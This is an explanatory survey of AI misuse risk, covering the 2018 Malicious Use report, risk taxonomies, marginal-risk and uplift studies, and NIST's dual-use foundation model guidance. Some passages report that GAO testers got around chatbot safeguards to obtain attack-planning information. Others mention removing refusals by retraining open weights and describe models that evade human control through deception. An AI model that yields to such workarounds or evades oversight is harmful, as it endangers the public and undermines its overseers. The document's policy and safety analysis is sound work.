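# Misuse risk: deliberate harmful use of AI as a risk category, from the 2018 Malicious Use report to NIST AI 800-1

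## What "misuse risk" means: the 2018 report and the accident, misuse and structure taxonomy

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. NIST, the US standards agency, uses much the same wording in its guidance for developers. Governments, AI companies and researchers use the term to distinguish this risk from accidents, in which an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, and from wider disruptions that can happen without deliberate misuse or a malfunction.

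Impersonation fraud is a clear case of misuse. Scammers generate a copy of an executive's voice or face and use it to trick someone into sending them money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which executives authorized transfers of millions to fraudsters. Such fraud meets the definition's three requirements: a person uses the model, intends to do harm with it, and causes harm. Without the intention, the harm is an accident, as when a faulty voice system misreads an instruction and pays the wrong account. An actor who clones her own voice for an audiobook causes no harm, so she isn't misusing the model. If no person directs the deception, and the model pursues an aim that neither its developers nor its users set, the problem is misalignment.

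In the fraud case, the voice model works as designed, and a more reliable model would make the fraud easier. Improving reliability therefore does little to prevent misuse, which is one reason to treat misuse as a separate category.

### The 2018 report

"Malicious use" is an older and slightly narrower phrase than "misuse risk". Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* because they thought the subject lacked a comprehensive analysis. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford, attended by specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from organizations including research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the security firm Endgame, and American think tanks and universities.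 They acknowledged that they disagreed on many points.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines malicious use "loosely", as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and judges harm from the victim's point of view. A government can therefore be a malicious user. The definition also covers people who attack an AI system without using one, for instance by altering a road sign so that a driverless car misreads it, and in this respect it is wider than misuse risk. The terminology was still unsettled, and the report gives algorithmic bias as an example of "unintentional forms of AI misuse", although most writers today would take misuse to imply intent.

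Later writers built categories out of what the Malicious Use report excluded. The report left unintended harms to the existing literature on AI safety and set aside indirect threats, such as mass unemployment. It also set aside "system-level threats" that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competing developers neglect safety, though it called these threats "real, important, and urgent". It considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by about 2023.

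"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argues that several properties of AI change the threats people face. AI is dual-use, meaning that the same capability serves good and bad ends. Software that looks for flaws in code, for example, helps both the defender who repairs them and the attacker who exploits them. AI systems are often efficient (once trained, they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person) and scalable (adding computing power or copies gets more of the task done). They can surpass human performance. They let an attacker stay anonymous and at a psychological distance from the victim. They spread quickly, since other researchers can often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. They also have weaknesses, such as "adversarial examples", which are inputs that an attacker designs so that a system misclassifies them.

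From these properties the authors derived three changes that they expected in the absence of adequate defenses.

The first was that existing threats would expand. An ordinary phishing email goes out to thousands of people and fools very few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one target and writes a message tailored to them, works better but takes skilled labor. If software does the research and writing, more people can carry out the attack, each can attempt it more often, and more targets become worth attacking. The attacker may not need to speak the victim's language. Anonymity and distance could also make people more willing to attack.

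AI would also create new threats. Software might imitate a particular stranger's voice, which few people can do, or steer every drone in a swarm, which no team of people could do. Defenders who adopt AI would also take on its weaknesses, so a single deceptive input could make every robot running the same system fail at once.

Finally, the typical character of attacks would change. They would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. Much of this follows from automation weakening a trade-off in phishing, where attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well.

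The authors divided threats into three domains and illustrated each with short fictions:

- **Digital security.** Jackie, who administers a security robot, sees an advertisement for model trains, a hobby that an AI system has picked out from her online profile as her weak spot. The brochure she opens contains malware, which steals her password the next time she logs in to the robot.
- **Physical security.** A cleaning robot enters a ministry's parking garage and joins the ministry's own machines of the same brand. It sweeps floors until it recognizes the finance minister, then heads for her, and a hidden bomb kills her.
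- **Political security.** Avinash, angry about corruption, posts rants online and orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. A "predictive civil disruption system" flags him as a threat, and a police officer comes to his office to take him away.

In the last story, the malicious user is the state. None of the three was meant as a firm prediction, and the Malicious Use report warned that some of its scenarios might not be technically possible within five years.

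The Malicious Use report makes four recommendations, three of which are hard to object to. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers; the field should borrow practices from computer security, such as "red teaming", in which an organization has people attack its own systems to find flaws; and more kinds of people should join the discussion. The other, more demanding recommendation is that AI researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they foresee harmful applications.

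The 2018 report also asked whether machine learning researchers, who customarily publish their results and often their source code, should sometimes delay or withhold them. It suggested studying risk assessments before publication, sharing of sensitive results only among trusted groups, and "central access", in which customers use a capability through a provider's service without getting the technology itself. It drew on precedents such as computer security, where researchers hold back software flaws until the vendor has had time to fix them. It also warned that companies could use misuse as an excuse for secrecy that serves their competitive interests. A year later, OpenAI tried a version of delayed publication when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The concern about openness still applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues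 point out that a developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

### How the forecasts have held up

The five-year window closed in early 2023. Most of the good evidence is more recent, so it is a better test of the forecasts' direction than of their timing.

The 2018 Malicious Use report correctly predicted that attackers would make more use of AI in cyberattacks. It identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI, and the winning program in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, had done poorly against human experts. By the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were actively using AI. In a later DARPA contest, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software,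 as well as some that they had not planted. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. It is still uncertain whether AI has made cyberattacks as a whole more frequent or more severe, since better detection would also increase the number of recorded attacks.

The 2018 report's forecast about impersonation is its clearest success. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real speech. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues also judge it very likely that AI contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfake attacks, but its role in the growth of data theft looks limited.

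The record on political manipulation is weaker. Brundage and colleagues thought that synthetic media might come to make up a large part of the information people see, and that protecting people from manipulation would be harder than protecting computers from hacking. In experiments, AI-generated arguments change minds at least as well as those of non-expert humans. Outside the laboratory, however, AI-generated material accounts for only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, and AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people shared the output widely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this is because getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, a point missing from the 2018 reasoning. Automation cuts the cost of production, which is most of the work of phishing because a phisher needs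 only the victim's address, but a propagandist still has to find an audience.

The largest omission in the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues is biology. The report forecast that AI would give unskilled people abilities that had required expertise, but its example was a self-aiming sniper rifle, and its physical scenarios involve drones and robots, not pathogens. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of AI scientists, warned that the same thing was happening in biology, where improving AI capabilities in tasks such as pathogen design were lowering the expertise needed for misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

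### The last step in the causal chain

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of the 2018 report's 26 authors, soon returned to what it had set aside. By early 2019, the risks of AI were usually divided into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an essay for the national security site Lawfare, accepted both categories but argued that they left out a great deal. Some later writers dispute the division for other reasons.

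Their definition of misuse is broader than malicious use. It covers people who use AI "in an unethical manner", and malicious uses are only "the clearest cases". An employer who uses face recognition to track staff all day could fall under this definition even if the only motive is to save money. They describe accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

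They object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system going wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of the guilty. But the chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated this with railways and the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking train schedules forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize fully or not at all, which helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive choices and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot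 and Dafoe called such risks structural.

They distinguished structural risk from misuse and accidents by asking what would happen if a single agent behaved differently. Changing one malicious person's motives or access could greatly reduce the chance of misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer could do the same for an accident. When the risk is structural, changing any one agent's behavior has little effect on it. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

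This test works better for classifying incidents than for classifying risks. The theft that used an executive's cloned voice would not have happened without the fraudster who cloned it, so the incident counts as misuse. But if cheap voice cloning lets thousands of people commit the same fraud, stopping one of them hardly changes the overall risk, and by the wording of the test that risk looks structural. Brundage and colleagues' argument about expanding threats has this form. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural view as a complement to the other two, and it works better that way than as a separate third category.

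Structural risk runs in two directions. In one, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. The main example in "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after being attacked. If AI made it easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines, that confidence would weaken, and even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Any resulting war need not involve AI weapons. The article presents the scenario as an illustration and treats its plausibility as unsettled.

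In the other direction, existing incentives shape how people build and deploy AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system, as the accident view would suggest. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineering alone would not have removed those pressures, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to regulation and legal liability within countries, and to shared norms and institutions between them.

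They claimed that structure also lies behind apparent cases of misuse, but their essay only suggests this and gives no worked example. The Uber crash, judged by its immediate cause, was an accident.

### The official categories

Governments began with the older pair of categories, misuse and accident. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host, 28 countries and the European Union attributed the substantial risks of the most advanced AI to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They added that serious harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional". Misuse was also the topic of the summit's opening roundtable, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the session chairs, lists as "Risks to Global Safety from Frontier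 AI Misuse".

Six months later, 27 countries and the EU were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their examples of severe risk, as quoted in The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), were a system that helps "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a system that evades human oversight. The malicious user in the weapons example is a non-state actor, whereas in the Avinash example it was the state that arrested him. The next summit, in Paris, limited its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to civil uses of AI, which its opening note describes as the approach of the earlier summits. Military uses therefore fall outside these texts, although Brundage and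 colleagues' definition could cover them.

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories only partly match the 2019 taxonomy.

| Source of the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bletchley Declaration | Bengio and colleagues |
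|---|---|---|---|
| A person's deliberate act | Misuse, including unethical use without malice | Intentional misuse | Malicious use |
| A system that behaves as nobody intended | Accident | Unintended issues of control | Malfunctions, including loss of control |
| AI's effects on society and incentives | Structural | No category among the frontier risks | Systemic risks |
| The effects of competition on AI development | Structural | No category among the frontier risks | A market failure that hampers risk management |

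The match is closest for misuse, although Bengio and colleagues define malicious use by the intention to cause harm, which excludes users who are unethical but mean no harm. Structural risk is no longer a single category. Part of it falls under systemic risks, which they define as risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI. (In EU law, the same term means risks that stem from the most capable models.) They examine two systemic risks, effects on the labor market and on human autonomy. These cover part of one direction of the 2019 argument, how AI affects society, but leave out the nuclear rivalry that was its main example. The other direction, how competition affects AI development, appears in a chapter on risk management. Companies that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to faster rivals, so the chapter treats competition as an obstacle to managing risks rather than as a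 kind of risk.

Bengio and colleagues describe their categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and some cases cross category boundaries. Their chapter on malicious use also covers chatbots that unintentionally foster dependence in users. Their discussion of loss of control, which they classify under malfunctions, includes people who might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human oversight, whether from malice or from a belief that humans should have less control. Under the definition of misuse risk, a person who does this to cause harm is misusing the system, even if the result looks like a machine out of control.

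## Marginal risk and uplift: how much danger a model adds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write believable paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it, for instance to produce fake news. The decision was an early trial of the delayed publication that the 2018 report had suggested, and it started an argument about how to tell whether the delay had prevented any harm.

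OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Its August progress report, *GPT-2* (2019), lists a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, followed on November 5 along with its code, according to the technology news site Synced (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. Each version served partly as a test for the next, and in August OpenAI still thought that misuse of the 774-million version might change its plan to release the largest.

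By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code, documentation or actual cases. It had also found that the model's text was convincing to readers and hard to detect, and that people could retrain the model for harmful purposes. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that a determined group could build a similar model without waiting for a release. Nine months without visible misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because good machine-written propaganda is hard to recognize.

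Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger to attract attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without backing it up. Lowe (2019), a former OpenAI intern, discussed the accusation of hype in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. That is a good reason to practice handling such research, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

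On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, with different safeguards for different users. According to "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI, by contrast, had staggered GPT-2's public release by model size. Because customers use Anthropic's model through its service, Anthropic can also tighten the safeguards later, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

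### Marginal risk

If others could soon build something like GPT-2 anyway, withholding it prevented less harm than the model was capable of causing. Researchers express this idea as marginal risk:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it*

Suppose that 1,000 fraudsters each make one attempt a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs a victim $10,000. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $300,000 and the marginal risk is $100,000. If the model also makes fraud easy enough to attract 500 more people, the expected harm is $450,000 and the marginal risk is $250,000. If banks also use the model and block half of the frauds that would have succeeded, the marginal risk falls to $25,000.

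The second term is harder to estimate because nobody observes the world without the model. An analyst has to decide whether people would instead use a search engine, last year's model, or a competitor's model that is just as good.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure for open-weight models. It has six steps, illustrated here with spear phishing:

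1. **Identify the threat.** Specify who would misuse the model and how, such as a criminal who has it write tailored emails to steal employees' passwords.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Find out how much spear phishing already happens without open-weight models.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** These include email filters and browser warnings about fake websites.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Compare what the criminal can do with the model to what he could do with a search engine or a closed model.
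5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** A machine-written email still has to get past the filter, so better filters may help whoever wrote it.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis might assume, for example, that criminals have the skill to run the model themselves.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to published work on threats including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Some disagreements arose because researchers addressed different steps or made different assumptions. However, for sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and good defenses hard to find.

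The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, used the same concept in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open-weight models or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. NIST also adopted marginal risk in AI 800-1, its guidance for developers.

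The NTIA's conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is reasonable if evidence of danger is likely to appear before the harm does. The approach is riskier for open-weight models than for others, because a government that later decides to impose restrictions can apply them only to future releases.

### A moving baseline

Each new model can add little danger while the total danger grows a great deal. In a hypothetical case, an attacker starts with a 5% chance of success, and each of ten successive releases raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. The first release raises it only to 5.5%, and each later increase also looks minor, but after ten releases the chance is about 13%. If every developer compares its model only with the one before, no developer has to justify the total increase.

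Competition makes this worse. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months ("Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", October 2026). If that gap holds, a hacking ability that only a closed model offers in January will be available for anyone to download by about August. The closed model's marginal risk then falls, but only because the alternative has become more dangerous. A company that releases a second open-weight model with the same ability can truthfully say that it adds almost no risk.

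Defenders of the framework reply that marginal risk is meant to inform the decision whether to release a model. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one deprives legitimate users of it and stops few attackers. They see a growing total risk as a reason to improve defenses, which work against every model at once and which the framework addresses in its third and fifth steps. The framework also doesn't require the baseline to be last month's model. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with existing technologies such as the internet, and a comparison with a fixed earlier date would show the 2.6-fold rise in the example.

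This reply works for the developer who comes second, but it does not help much with the first, whose release becomes part of everyone else's baseline. Analysts could address this by reporting both what each model adds to what is available today and the total change since a fixed date. They could also treat the first open-weight release at a given level of ability as more serious than those that follow. The Epoch AI estimate also suggests that restricting access gives defenders roughly half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool, which helps a lot if they use the time.

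### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies are the main source of numbers for arguments about marginal risk. In a typical study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group is allowed to use AI models, while the control group usually has only the internet. The uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

The meaning of a study's result depends on its control group and the outcome it measures. Some studies give the control group only a basic internet search, while others give it specialized software or access to human experts. The outcome might be a test score, the quality of a written plan, or success in a laboratory. Studies of novices address the fear that AI will let many more people do what only specialists could do before, while studies of experts show whether AI makes already capable people more dangerous.

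Organizations define "uplift" differently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, note that the research organization RAND counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, whereas the UK AI Safety Institute uses the term for help with real-world harm. OpenAI has used it to compare one version of a model with another, without human participants. Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for randomized controlled trials in AI evaluation, including a much stricter threshold than usual for claiming a new effect.

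### Two studies of novices in biology

Early uplift studies, including RAND's and OpenAI's from 2024, mostly tested whether people could find information and plan on paper. Two studies from 2026 went further, and their results seem to conflict.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for dual-use work in virology. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with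 AI tools blocked. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

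So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about a third of the time. They therefore pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

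In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reached a much more alarming result with tasks done at a computer. They used eight sets of difficult problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills took the coding problems, and most did only one task, in one condition.

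The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose by a slightly smaller factor, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight problem sets. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues could make the comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

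On most of the problem sets, however, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices it was helping. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60% and assisted novices 42%. Many participants apparently failed to get the model's best answer or didn't trust it, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty, which is worrying, although a direct test of the safeguards would be stronger evidence.

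| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 10 novices on written tasks, 47 on coding tasks |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Outcome | Completed laboratory work | Correct answers and working code |
| Without models | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| With models | 5.2% finished the core tasks | Just over 17% accuracy |
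| Pooled estimate | 1.42 times the chance of success (0.74–2.62) | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (2.63–6.87) |

Both studies used models of the same generation, so better models cannot explain the gap. The tasks differed far more than the models did. A novice can solve a test question by copying a model's correct answer, but a novice in a laboratory who gets correct instructions still has to carry them out by hand. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Test questions are also already written in an expert's vocabulary, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and often could not tell when an answer was wrong.

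Zhang and colleagues' written results depend on ten people, most of them paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers, so those without models may not have tried very hard. Some participants in the study had also tested language models before. Hong and colleagues' study had the stronger design but too few successes. Together, the studies suggest that by mid-2025 models had made the knowledge part of the work much easier for beginners and the practical part perhaps a little easier. How much this adds to the risk depends on which part was stopping people. Hong and colleagues did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which someone planning real harm would also have to do.

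### What uplift studies miss

Both studies are also out of date as measures of model capability, since the best models available in late 2026 are considerably stronger. This is a general problem with uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, and several said the technology changed faster than they could measure it. A developer may update a model halfway through a trial without telling the researchers. Repeating the trial on the next model means recruiting new volunteers, and by then people are generally better at using AI. One practitioner pointed out that safety decisions depend on what users will be able to do over the next few years, while a study measures what they can do now.

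Researchers also cannot recruit the people they worry about most. Students stand in for terrorists and criminals, who have different motives and may be far more patient. A study also has to pick one route to harm, so finding no uplift there is weak evidence about the others. Control groups are becoming harder to maintain too, now that search engines and ordinary software include AI. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the result a "boiling frog" problem. As the comparison group's tools improve, the baseline rises, so measured uplift can stay small while everyone becomes more capable.

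All of these limits concern how much a model improves one person's chance of success. In the fraud example, the largest increase in harm came from the 500 additional fraudsters, and no uplift study would have counted them.

The US government has started to work on common methods. On November 24, 2026, NIST published a first draft of SP 2400-801, open for comment until February 22. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the government's new term for AI.

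Recent government tests show why the comparison group matters. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, posed as a malicious user of four popular chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each chatbot produced information that could help someone plan a physical attack in less than 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every test, but the testers always got around them. GAO then used experts and its own research to check that the information was viable.

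The tests are good evidence of these serious safeguard failures. But GAO's summary describes no comparison with people who tried to make the same plans without AI. An amateur might have found some of what the chatbots supplied with a short search, but might not have been able to get other parts without AI. Giving a second team the same 12 hours and an ordinary search engine would help separate the two.

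## The dual-use foundation model and NIST's guidance on managing misuse

A developer can learn from an uplift study how much a model helps people do something dangerous, but not which models need such a study or what to do about a worrying result. The US government tried to settle both questions. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order called the models of most concern "dual-use foundation models".

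The U.S. AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, then wrote NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidance for companies that develop dual-use foundation models. It released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2024 and a second draft under the same title six months later, in 2025.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The first part of the definition in Section 3(k) of the order covers models that are trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and are useful in a wide range of contexts. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label examples by hand. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have been far too small to meet the definition.

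The rest of the definition concerns danger. The model must show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

- It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
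- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Size and training method exclude few large models, so whether one counts as a dual-use foundation model depends mostly on the test of dangerous performance. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models of the required size, or about 120 without the narrowly specialized ones. They thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks. But the order doesn't specify what counts as "high levels of performance", and they expected some companies to err on the side of caution. They suggested that NIST list some models that clearly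 qualify and some that clearly don't, and leave the rest open, since nobody yet knew which models were dangerous.

A model still counts as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer adds safeguards. If a model can write working attack code but refuses to, a user may find a wording that gets past the refusal, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusal away. If safeguards took a model out of the definition, a developer could also escape the guidance by adding an untested filter.

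The example about evading human control differs from the other two. Weapons and cyberattacks usually involve a person who wants to cause harm, but a model might deceive its overseers without being told to, which would be loss of control. The wording could also cover a person who uses a model to escape oversight. The institute built its guidance on this definition but limited both drafts to deliberate misuse, excluding accidental harm. The first draft listed "deception and obfuscation" among the possible misuses, but the institute dropped it from the list in the second.

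As a result, a model could count as dual-use because it can evade human control, yet none of the guidance's objectives covers a model that does so on its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with misalignment, said in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that further guidance was needed on accidents and misalignment. US guidance on AI that acts without instruction followed in October 2026.

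The order also set a threshold of computing power, which is easy to confuse with the definition. Companies had to notify the Department of Commerce about models that they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report the results of red teaming. The threshold measures what goes into a model, while section 3(k) is about what the model can do. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

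*6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,*

about a sixteenth of the threshold. If it performed well enough at dangerous tasks, it would still be a dual-use foundation model. Schuett and colleagues proposed linking the two, so that any model above the threshold would presumptively meet the definition.

### What the guidance covers

In the second draft, the institute expanded its definition of misuse risk to state that risk combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe can therefore be a greater risk than a near-certain petty crime.

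The guidance is about harm to public safety and national security. Its main scenarios are the kinds of weapons named in the order, cyberattacks, and sexual abuse imagery, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The imagery fits the guidance poorly because people can make it with small, specialized image generators that fall outside the definition. Many of the voice-cloning tools that fraudsters use probably fall outside it too. The institute acknowledged that smaller models can also be misused, but left them to other guidance.

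Developers work toward seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk associated with deployments.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

### One model from plan to release

Before training a language model, a company can look for proxy models, which are models already in use that probably have similar abilities. Its staff can then collect evidence of how people have misused those models and how well the safeguards worked. This gives them only a rough forecast of the new model's risks. More data and computing power usually make a model better, but the institute cautions that their relationship to any particular danger is uncertain.

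The staff then write threat profiles. One describes a criminal gang with modest programming skills that wants to extort money from hospitals. The gang would use Heron to find flaws in hospital networks and write code to exploit them, and patients would suffer when doctors lost access to medical records. A hostile state might use the same ability differently, so it gets its own profile. The profiles will never cover every threat, because people can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer hasn't thought of.

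For each profile, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what the gang could do using existing tools. Suppose the gang and others like it already carry out 20 successful attacks a year, at an average cost of $2 million each, and that Heron without safeguards would raise the number to 30. The 10 extra attacks make the marginal risk $20 million a year. These figures are invented. The institute doesn't prescribe any, and it also accepts qualitative assessments. A real estimate would be much harder to make, because an attack involves a series of tasks and a model may help with only some of them.

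The company then plans which safeguards to match to Heron's expected abilities and what to do if tests go badly. If the plan relies on keeping the weights secret, the company should continue development only while it can adequately protect them, including from its own employees. It might require two people to approve any access.

Testing begins with cheap automated exercises, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If Heron does well on them, the company moves on to more realistic and expensive tests. Evaluators should try to get the model's best performance by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training it further, since an attacker could do the same. A red team also tries to get past the safeguards, but the company must consider that real criminals may have more time or different skills than the red team. Some tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run, and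 some require knowledge about weapons that governments guard closely. A good score on a simple test may also mean little in the real world.

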